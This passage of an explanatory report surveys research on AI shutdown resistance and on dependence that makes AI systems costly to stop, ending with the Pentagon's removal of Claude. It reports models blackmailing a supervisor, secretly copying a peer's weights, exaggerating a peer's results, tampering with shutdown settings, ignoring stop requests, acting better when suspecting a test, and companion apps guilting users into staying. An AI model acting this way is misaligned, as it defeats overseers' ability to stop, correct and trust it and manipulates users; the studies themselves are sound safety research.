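Researchers at Anthropic tested a different kind of resistance, in which a model acts against the person who decides to shut it down. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave models access to a fictional company's emails, from which a model could learn that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The leading models blackmailed the supervisor in 79% to 96% of runs. Some models resorted to blackmail even when they faced only replacement and their goal did not conflict with the company's. Explicit instructions against such behaviour did not reliably prevent it. Ambiguous instructions are a less plausible explanation here than for the maths result, because an instruction to do a job well can't reasonably be read as permission to blackmail a colleague.

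However, the scenario is very contrived. The emails supply a threat, a deadline and a secret that could avert the threat, and leave the model few other ways to respond. A newer set of tests, *AM-Bench* (2026), is somewhat more natural. In its shutdown scenario, the model acts as an administrative assistant working through an inbox of ordinary tasks, and may or may not come across the threat and the opportunity to avert it while using its tools.

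Prompts in such experiments also tend to stress how important the model's goal is. According to Fortune (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that scheming and sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts left out such language, which businesses almost never use in their prompts.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Potter and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, put seven models in situations where following an order would shut down or delete another AI system. Toback, in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, describes a case in which a fictional company tells Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server that holds the weights of a smaller agent, the numbers that make up a trained model. Gemini copied the weights to another server and hid what it had done. Other models exaggerated a peer's performance to save it from deletion, or tampered with the settings that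 allowed its shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of peers it had reason to trust in 99.7% of trials. The models did these things even though, as Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune, the prompts did not emphasise goals or tasks.

The argument from instrumental convergence doesn't straightforwardly predict this result. A model told to clear a server gets no closer to finishing by saving what is on it. The researchers suggested to Fortune (2026) that the models may be imitating a human tendency to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Toback adds that safety training against causing harm may have spread to cases where it shouldn't apply. If so, some resistance could come from values that developers meant to instil. A hospital that told a second agent to retire its faulty scheduling agent could not assume that the second agent would comply,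 even if the second agent had nothing to lose by doing so.

### Newer models in ordinary work

Thorstad argues against generalising from Palisade's study because it covers a single task in which a model could do no significant harm, clearer instructions can remove the effect, and he thinks the problem lies largely with Grok 4. That last point slightly understates the problem in the other twelve models, since Palisade's 23.4% figure for o4-mini also came from trials with an instruction to allow the shutdown. His objection to relying on one task is fair, but other studies cover a wider range of situations.

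Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, criticise Anthropic's study for relying on a small set of scenarios written by hand. Their benchmark, IMPRESS, uses language models to generate many realistic scenarios in which the instructions are harmless and all the equipment works. In one, an assistant summarises patient records for doctors in an overcrowded hospital, and the risk is that it will send the records to an outside service to save time. Misaligned behaviour was common among the 21 agents tested, and its rate varied with the agent's motive, the kind of risk, and the model's size and design. A language model judged the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, so an agent could count as misaligned without doing any harm. Safety instructions in the prompt did not reliably prevent misaligned behaviour, so the clearer wording that worked so well in the maths task may be less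 effective in more varied settings.

The broadest evidence on recent models comes from *ShutdownMod* (2026), by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley. They cut off records of an agent at work at some point, inserted a request to stop and observed what the model did next. The records came from two sets of standard programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The team ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using six kinds of request, such as a plain order to stop, a notice that the task's sponsors had cancelled it, and a warning that the budget was nearly gone.

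An agent that receives such a request has to consider whether it is genuine. Attackers can hide false instructions in the material an agent reads, so a line in a spreadsheet could wrongly halt a hospital's scheduling agent. Biyani and colleagues therefore let the model check a digital signature before it chose to stop, postpone or refuse. With the check available, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developer conversations. The researchers also ran tests without the check, and others with false requests planted in the data to see whether the models would stop when they shouldn't.

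| Model | Failed to stop, developer conversations | Failed to stop, Terminal-Bench | Failed to stop, Terminal-Bench without signature check | Stopped on a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.1% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
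| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A single failure rate can be misleading. When Anthropic's Fable 5 had no way to check who sent a shutdown request, it ignored 23% of requests on Terminal-Bench, but it also ignored all but one of the planted requests. When it could check, its failure rate was 0% on Terminal-Bench and 0.1% on SWE-bench. Its apparent resistance was probably caution about who was asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, stopped readily for its operators and almost as readily for an attacker.

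Suspicion doesn't explain all the failures, since 61% of those in the developer conversations came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. A few seem to have come from confusion. In 18.5% of the developer-conversation failures, the model agreed to stop and then chose the option to postpone. In about a third, it said either that the task came first or that it had nearly finished. Responses giving one of these two reasons made up roughly one in 200 of all responses in the developer conversations and about one in 100 on Terminal-Bench. Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reason may not be its real one.

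Other patterns fit the idea that an unfinished task drives some of the resistance. The cancellation notice, which leaves nothing to finish, produced the fewest failures in all three collections. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's failure rate rose from 1.6% near the start of the task to 6.1% near the end, when a stop would waste the most effort. Kimi treated a budget warning as a reason to hurry, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On Terminal-Bench, however, failures became less common towards the end, mostly because Qwen treated the requests as suspicious less often.

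These rates are far below Palisade's, and Grok 4.6 does much better than Grok 4 did, but the differences don't measure progress because the two studies count different things. In Palisade's study, a model failed by interfering with a shutdown that was already on its way. In *ShutdownMod*, the stop depends on the agent's cooperation, so an agent fails if it just carries on with its work. Most failures on the programming tasks took this form, without any open refusal, so an operator who watched only for refusals would miss them. An operator who can cut the power doesn't need the agent's cooperation, and the study doesn't test whether an agent would try to prevent the operator from cutting it.

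### Models that suspect a test

All these studies use staged shutdowns, and models often detect this. When Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply in DeepMind's original maths task, 33% of its responses included speculation about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. After the team warned the model to comply, it failed less often, but 89% of the remaining failures included this speculation.

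A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports the company's tests of the model, tries to measure how often the model acts on it. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal states to look for cases where it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema criticises the card for barely estimating how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

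A model that behaves better when it recognises a shutdown test will look safer than it is. A quick experiment on cheating by the forum user peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gives some evidence of this. Telling the model in one added line that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of runs. The previous version's cheating fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it concerns one artificial task, but a model that responds like this could pass any shutdown test it recognised.

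In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite bias. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for had a large effect, and the direction depended on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap between tests and real use was widest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

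That fits the escape-room account of the maths task. A model will try to beat the shutdown if it thinks the test is about ingenuity, and will comply if it thinks the test is about obedience. Palisade's high rates may therefore overstate how often the same models would resist shutdown in a hospital, while the perfect scores under DeepMind's clarified wording may be partly due to models recognising what the researchers wanted. No single adjustment can correct for this, because the error depends on what each model guesses the test is about.

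Resistance can still be meaningful evidence when a model says it thinks the situation is unreal. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated replays of a July 2026 test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model voices such suspicions. A model that wrongly concludes that a real person is simulated could make the same mistake about a real order to halt.

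Developers can't easily tell how much of the problem their tests reveal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limit of its own assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. More realistic tests should help. In *ShutdownMod*, outside judges found tests built from real developer conversations much harder to recognise as tests than those built from standard tasks. Three of the seven models still sometimes failed to stop in the conversation-based tests.

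## How does dependence make an AI system too costly to stop?

The hospital that dismissed its schedulers can still switch off its agent, but would then have no other way to do the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, argues that people's practical ability to take the work back matters in such cases, not their nominal right to do so. Economists have studied a milder version of this problem for decades, in which customers find it expensive to change suppliers.

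Klemperer (2005) traces switching costs in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* to any investment that a customer makes for one seller and would have to repeat for another. Someone who changes banks has to close one account and open another, and someone who changes software has to learn the new program. The hospital made many such investments when it connected the scheduling agent to its payroll, taught the ward managers to read the agent's rotas and paid for a security review. Large switching costs produce lock-in, although Farrell and Klemperer (2006) note in *Coordination and Lock-In* that it is seldom absolute. Customers can usually leave if they are willing to pay enough.

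Suppliers therefore have reason to offer new customers a bargain and charge them more once they are stuck. Some also raise switching costs on purpose. Klemperer's example is Gillette, which repeatedly changed the design of its razors so that rivals couldn't sell compatible blades. In the simplest economic models, the early bargain exactly compensates customers for the high prices they pay later. Farrell and Klemperer think it seldom does so exactly. Even if it did, a discount in the first year wouldn't help the hospital stop a faulty agent in the third year.

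A whole market can get locked in as well. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) describes a model in which each technology improves as more people adopt it, so a small early lead tends to grow, even if it came about by chance. The market may settle on a technology that isn't the best, and ordinary taxes and subsidies may not be enough to shift it. *Path Dependence*, an introduction to the subject, gives the example of railway gauges, which are worth more to a railway when more connecting lines use them. Similarly, if all the hospitals in a region used the same agent to share nurses and beds, a hospital that stopped the agent would also lose access to its neighbours' staff.

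*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts Arthur's model to people who hand their work to AI. The benefit to each user is P/C + rn, where P is the quality of the results, C is the effort needed to get them, n is the number of people who delegate, and r is what a user gains from each person who delegates. Quality falls as n rises, because errors go unnoticed and people get worse at judging the results.

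Suppose doing a job by hand is worth 9 to each user (the numbers are invented). At first, P/C is 10 and hardly anybody else delegates, so using AI is slightly better than working by hand. Later, P/C falls to 7, but the convenience of using the same tools as everyone else adds 5. Delegating is now worth 12, so nobody goes back to working by hand, even though AI now gives worse results for the effort.

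### What the hospital would have to rebuild

If the hospital stops its agent, it can switch to a replacement or do without one. Either way, it has to rebuild some of what it adapted to the agent or gave up because of the agent. The times below are rough guesses for a hospital like this one.

| Layer | What the hospital or its users must rebuild | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and integrations | Instructions, tests, and connections to payroll, bed and theatre systems | Days to weeks |
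| Data and security certification | Records that another system can read, and approvals for privacy, security and safety | Months |
| Workflows | Who does what, by when and with whose approval | Months to a year |
| Staff and skills | A team that can do the work without the agent | Months to years |
| Emotional attachment | The habits and feelings that users have formed around one particular system | Different for each person |

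*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes how organisations may fit their tests, tools, knowledge bases and staff skills to specific models, so moving the top layer to another system can involve more than copying text. A sentence that made the old model follow the cardiac ward's staffing rule might not work on a new one. The hospital would have to try the new model on several weeks of past rotas before trusting it with next week's.

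Certification takes longer, largely because the hospital has to wait for outsiders. A reviewer may need to see how the new system stores patient records and what it does when it fails, and hiring more programmers won't speed this up much. In an emergency, though, the authorities could waive or shorten some of the checks.

Dependence through workflows is harder to see. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) partly attributes lock-in with older business software, such as SAP's and Oracle's, to the processes that organisations build around it. In the hospital, surgeons may book theatres by Tuesday noon because the agent publishes its rota that afternoon, and cleaners, porters and temporary nurses may plan around the same time. A replacement that needs the bookings on Monday would change the weekly schedules of hundreds of people.

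If the hospital only wants to move to another agent, it doesn't have to address the fourth layer, since the new agent will do the schedulers' work. It needs the schedulers back if it has to manage without any agent. Emotional attachment is different because someone who was fond of the old system may not accept a replacement, even one that does the job equally well. This is unlikely to matter much for an agent that manages a rota, but it can be most of the difficulty of stopping a system that people use for company.

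### The stopping threshold

Suppose stopping a system costs S for certain, and leaving it on leads to a harm of size L with probability p. The expected cost of leaving it on is p × L. An operator that wants to minimize its expected costs will stop the system only if p × L is greater than S, that is, if p is greater than S/L.

If the feared harm is $10 billion and stopping the system costs $10 million, the operator stops it once they think the probability of harm is above 0.1%. If people come to rely on the system and the cost of stopping it rises to $500 million, the threshold rises to 5%. The system is no more dangerous than before, but an operator who would once have stopped it after a warning of a 2% chance of harm now leaves it running.

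The threshold S/L assumes that the operator bears both the cost of stopping and the harm. Often the operator bears the whole cost of stopping, in lost revenue and broken contracts, while much of the harm falls on patients, bystanders or other companies. If it ignores the harm to others, its threshold rises to S divided by its own share of L.

| Cost of stopping | Operator bears all of the $10 billion harm | Operator bears 20% | Operator bears 5% |
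|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| $500 million | 5% | 25% | 100% |

In the bottom right-hand corner, the operator has no financial reason to stop the system even when disaster is certain. Liability law, insurance and conscience lower the threshold, but a company can't lose more than it owns. A firm worth $500 million that causes $10 billion of damage can pay for at most 5% of it, so it is in the 5% column whatever the courts decide.

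The calculation also assumes that a stop would prevent all of the harm. If it would prevent only half, every threshold in the table would double, and no probability would be high enough to justify a stop in the bottom right-hand corner.

Operators can also go wrong by deciding one week at a time. Suppose an operator that bears all the harm believes there is a 6% chance of the $10 billion disaster over the coming year, spread evenly across the weeks. Its expected loss is $600 million, so it should pay the $500 million to stop. But the expected loss in any single week is only about $12 million, which makes it tempting to wait for more evidence. An operator that reasons this way every week will run the whole year's risk without ever deciding to. Waiting is worthwhile only if the operator expects to learn something that could change its mind or to find a cheaper way to stop.

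### Collingridge's dilemma

A technology tends to become harder to stop just as people find out whether they need to stop it. David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology, described this problem in 1980. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains his argument with the example of the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. By the time the harms were obvious, change was difficult. Collingridge blamed this on interdependence, since changing one established technology means changing many others.

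In the first month, the hospital could easily have stopped its agent, and even a 0.1% chance of serious harm would have justified doing so. But the agent had produced only four rotas, and nobody knew about the fault on the cardiac ward. After two years, the managers have plenty of evidence about the fault, but they now need a much higher probability of harm to justify stopping the agent.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply if they turn out to be wrong, which he called *corrigible*, because he doubted that better predictions could solve the problem. Soares and colleagues later used the same word for an agent that accepts correction. The two properties are independent. The second hospital's agent accepts correction, but the hospital cannot quickly and cheaply correct its decision to deploy it. Genus and Stirling argue in *Collingridge and the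 dilemma of control* that later writers often overlook his other advice, such as keeping several technical options open and managing how entrenched a technology becomes.

Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can work out how much to spend on it without predicting how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. Collingridge's advice is therefore no use in a particular case if prediction is as hopeless as he thought. Croy thinks that most technologies allow some prediction, and that developers should make sure at least some of the options they pursue are easy to correct.

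This objection has less force for a hospital than for a carmaker in 1908, because the hospital only has to foresee that it may have to do without the agent for some reason, not the specific fault on the cardiac ward. The reason could be a fault, a break-in, an unpaid bill or a supplier's bankruptcy, for example, and a rota that staff can draw up by hand is useful in all these cases. Croy's question about how much to spend remains, but the hospital can at least make a rough estimate.

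### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

The best-known evidence on lost skills comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps in late 2021. The tool then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre to give doctors time to get used to the tool.

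Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. This is probably the source of the "about 6%" drop in the 2026 international report. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

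The study is still only a before-and-after comparison. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the two groups of patients differed in several ways, and that statistical adjustment may not have fully corrected for this. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent looking for growths as they withdrew the instrument, which can make a large difference to how many they find. The number per patient of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, hardly changed. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, classes the loss of unassisted skill as a signal that needs further testing, because the evidence for it comes from this one study.

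A Norwegian trial came closer to testing what happens after an AI system is stopped. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an AI tool, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
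|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the tool than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ because, when researchers measured the Polish doctors' unassisted work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss of skill may therefore be temporary. If so, stopping an AI tool of this kind would do less harm than the Polish figures suggest.

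The Norwegian result isn't conclusive either. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, and the less experienced group was still learning, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill. A study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, is also reassuring. Detection rates without AI did not decline over three years, although learning could have hidden a loss there too.

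A more important limit is that all of these doctors kept doing colonoscopies. The tool drew a box around a suspicious patch, and the doctor did everything else. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried a similar tool for three months, saw no significant improvement and didn't continue with it. Dropping the tool was probably easy because the doctors were still doing the work themselves. The hospital with the scheduling agent can't expect its schedulers to regain their skills with a few weeks of practice, because they no longer work there.

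Training new people can take a long time. Pedersen and colleagues cite thresholds of 325 colonoscopies on men and 539 on women for a trainee to reach an adequate detection rate. Drawing up a rota is easier to learn than performing a colonoscopy, but the hospital would still have to find somebody to teach it.

There is more theory than evidence about how complete delegation affects people's abilities. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people's ability drops abruptly once AI passes a certain level of performance, and recovers only slowly after the AI is gone. When the AI in the model is very capable, people who do a fifth of their tasks without it keep 92% more of their ability than in the baseline case. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, so it isn't a sound basis for staffing decisions. The prediction of slow recovery is worth testing in jobs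 that people have handed over entirely, since the colonoscopy studies don't provide evidence about those.

### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

People can also become dependent because a company wants them to. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined six popular apps that offer users an artificial friend or partner. For each app, a language model played the user 200 times, chatting for four exchanges and then saying goodbye. Two people checked the replies for emotional pressure to stay, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving early or hinting at something they would miss.

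| App | Farewells that met with manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. To test whether such replies work, the researchers then had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. After a polite farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity explained much of that reply's effect, and people did not enjoy themselves more. More controlling replies made people angry enough to answer back. In a sample of participants who kept writing after a manipulative farewell, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

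This looks like dependence created by commercial design, which doesn't require the model to have any aim of its own. The first five apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising or purchases, which longer use tends to increase. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, sold no premium extras at the time and never pressured anyone. De Freitas and colleagues infer the commercial motive from this pattern, but didn't observe any company deciding to build the behaviour in. Some of the behaviour may come from characters that imitate clingy people in fiction. But a company that sees it in its app and leaves it alone is still responsible for the result.

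The experiment measured extra minutes of use on one occasion, so it does not show that anybody became unable to give up an app. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app, so the tactics could reduce dependence in the long run. Stronger evidence of attachment comes from how people react when a company takes something away. De Freitas and colleagues mention that Replika users reported something like grief after the app removed its erotic roleplay. That distress is part of the harm done by stopping a system, and a company that has encouraged attachment has made its own product harder to withdraw.

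### One model, one supplier, or AI as such

There is a good case that lock-in to AI is weaker than it appears. Many organisations run models from several suppliers, and software sends requests to those models through similar interfaces. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* compares buying business software with using AI to write it in-house. A company that writes its own still depends on a supplier of AI models, but several suppliers offer comparable ones and the company can take its code elsewhere, so switching costs are lower than with bought software. AI agents can also do much of the work of a migration, such as rewriting prompts, converting records and running tests, which might once have taken an organisation months.

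How far this helps depends on what the organisation relies on:

- *One model.* The hospital's prompts and tests fit a particular version. If that version has a fault, the hospital needs another model, which could come from the same supplier.
- *One supplier.* The hospital's data, contracts and approvals tie it to one company. If an intruder takes over that company's systems, the hospital needs a different company.
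- *AI as such.* Nobody at the hospital can do the work without an AI system of some kind. If the hazard affects every suitable model, or the authorities halt them all, the hospital needs people or older software.

The argument that customers can avoid lock-in is strong for a single model and fairly good for a single supplier. Similar interfaces and migration agents make the top layer of the earlier table easy to rebuild, though they help less with approvals and workflows. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* also predicts that lock-in will deepen for companies that buy finished software, as suppliers add AI features that make it harder to leave. A backup supplier may be less useful than it appears if thousands of other customers need it at the same time.

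None of this makes it easier to manage without AI. It could even make that harder, since a manager who knows that three other companies sell scheduling agents may feel safer dismissing the last human scheduler. The migration agents can't help if they are stopped too. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* describes a related kind of lock-in, in which an organisation depends on particular AI models to produce its software. If the organisation lost the ability to write software without any AI, it would struggle to build what it needed to end that dependence.

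Some equipment has no manual controls. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) gives the examples of self-driving vehicles without steering wheels and industrial control systems without controls for a human operator. Even a fully skilled person couldn't take over such equipment until somebody rebuilt it.

*AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a position paper by Kim, Lee and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is about dependence on AI as such. They argue that heavy reliance on AI erodes people's skills and ability to function independently, and leaves whole systems vulnerable when AI becomes unavailable or is compromised. They think this is already happening to individuals, societies and nations, and that AI safety research has neglected it in favour of technical alignment and the regulation of AI's effects on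 society.

The complaint about neglect is fair. *Brainrot* (2026) surveys the work of leading AI developers and papers at the main AI conferences, and likewise finds that both have concentrated on other risks and neglected deskilling and addiction. Economists have written a great deal about lock-in, but mostly about customers who can't easily change sellers rather than societies that can't do without the product.

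The claim that lock-in is already in progress is harder to accept. Kim and colleagues develop it through detailed scenarios, which can show how a disruption might spread but not how likely it is or how far lock-in has gone. The colonoscopy studies give the claim mixed support in individual doctors. Kim and colleagues' definition also combines conditions that can occur separately. A hospital could keep a highly skilled staff and still be helpless without the AI system because its new equipment has no manual controls, or its doctors could lose a skill that the hospital can easily replace by hiring.

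Kim and colleagues classify dependence by who is dependent, whereas the list above classifies it by what they depend on. A government would need to know both. A country whose hospitals all use one foreign company's models may be in serious trouble if that company cuts them off, even if every hospital could switch suppliers within a few months. Using ten suppliers would remove that threat, but if the hospitals had no schedulers left, the country would have no good way to respond to a fault that all ten shared.

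## What happened when AI models people relied on were withdrawn?

Three real withdrawals in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what the imaginary hospital with the faulty rota would face. The US military had to give up Anthropic's Claude, Anthropic disabled two new models for everyone after a government directive, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The difficulties came from people who wanted to keep the model or had built their work around it, and no model appears to have interfered with its own removal.

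### The Pentagon's order to drop Claude

Claude was the first of the most advanced AI models to run on the US government's classified networks, according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision…*. It got there in late 2024 through a partnership with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, a defence software company. Tiron (2026), in *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*, reported that for most of the next year or so, Claude was the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Anthropic also won a $200 million defence contract in July 2025.

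Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of a later court opinion, describes how these limits led to a dispute with the Defense Department. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

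The next day, President Trump told government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026), he gave Anthropic six months to transfer its services to another provider.

The war with Iran began the day after that, and the military reportedly used Claude in its strikes within hours of the order. A Reuters report carried by Air Force Times in March said that Claude was still supporting operations there. This did not defy the order, which allowed six months. Amodei was preparing to fight the order in court, but he also wanted to avoid an abrupt stop. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that his priorities included making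 sure forces did not lose important tools in the middle of major combat operations.

The length of the phase-out is evidence of dependence. The department cited urgency as its reason for blacklisting Anthropic without advance notice. Yet a 6 March memo gave commanders 180 days to remove the company's products, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. That period ended on 2 September.

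### Why removing Claude took months

"It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones," a source close to Palantir told Scientific American for *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The article estimated that a swap would take minutes, but argued that retraining people who had learned to rely on Claude would take much longer.

The software and approvals between the model and the people using it also made the model harder to replace, as they would for the hospital. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps armed forces analyze intelligence and choose targets, used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source in Air Force Times said Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software.

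The replacements also had to pass security reviews. Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said it could take months. On 17 March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

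The argument about retraining comes from Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official. People who have used Claude for months know which prompts it handles badly and which of its answers need a second look. A new model makes different mistakes, so for a while its users will check for the wrong ones, and the most expert users will have the most to relearn. Kahn told Scientific American that this could slightly increase the risk of automation bias, the tendency to leave too much to a machine.

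Kahn's point is a plausible prediction, not a measured result. Kahn also identifies a problem that a deadline can't account for, because users face it after the old model is gone. This problem differs from the loss of skill in the colonoscopy studies, because an analyst who has forgotten nothing about intelligence work can still make mistakes with an unfamiliar model.

Many users didn't want to give up Claude. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement, as one Pentagon technologist put it to Reuters, because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of a federal agency planned to delay, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors wondered whether to switch fully to a rival or to leave Anthropic in a way that let them return quickly.

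Not all of this reluctance came from dependence. An IT contractor said the Pentagon's career IT staff thought the order was stupid and hated it because they had finally got operators comfortable with AI. People who disagree with an order may delay carrying it out even if they would lose little by obeying. Others did stand to lose something, such as developers who would have to abandon agents they had made for searching large amounts of data.

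Still, most people seem to have complied. One official said nobody wanted to end their career over it, and that staff were doing some of Claude's former work by hand in Excel. That was slow, but it gave them a fallback of sorts. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected minimal effects because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models for any part of its work.

### Did the Pentagon meet its deadline?

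The department missed its first target. By July, it was working towards a "new target" of the end of September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*. Parts of the department moved faster. In a 9 July memo obtained by Breaking Defense, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report all uses of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September.

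On 10 September, eight days after the original 180-day deadline, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that all the Maven work had moved months earlier and that the rest was on track to move by the end of the month. So the evidence that the department met its second deadline is a forecast by one of the officials responsible for the move.

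Even so, the department did most of the job in about half the time that Saunders thought certification alone could take. It had other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and xAI's Grok was another option. The department could also hurry its own reviewers. Saunders was also talking about whole systems, and replacing only the model inside existing software may need less scrutiny.

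How much quality the military lost is less clear. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either, but he had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and had a strong motive to play down the loss. The IT contractor who spoke to Reuters in March thought Claude was the best model and said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

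One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents or use AI inside an email inbox, so the gap is weak evidence about the models themselves. Michael conceded that relying on one model had been a mistake, whether or not there was a dispute with Anthropic.

### What the courts decided

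Two courts reached opposite conclusions because the government had used two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the wider blacklist but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's ban by two votes to one. It was considering a 2018 law on supply-chain security, which has different requirements (Deutscher, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon’s Claude ban*).

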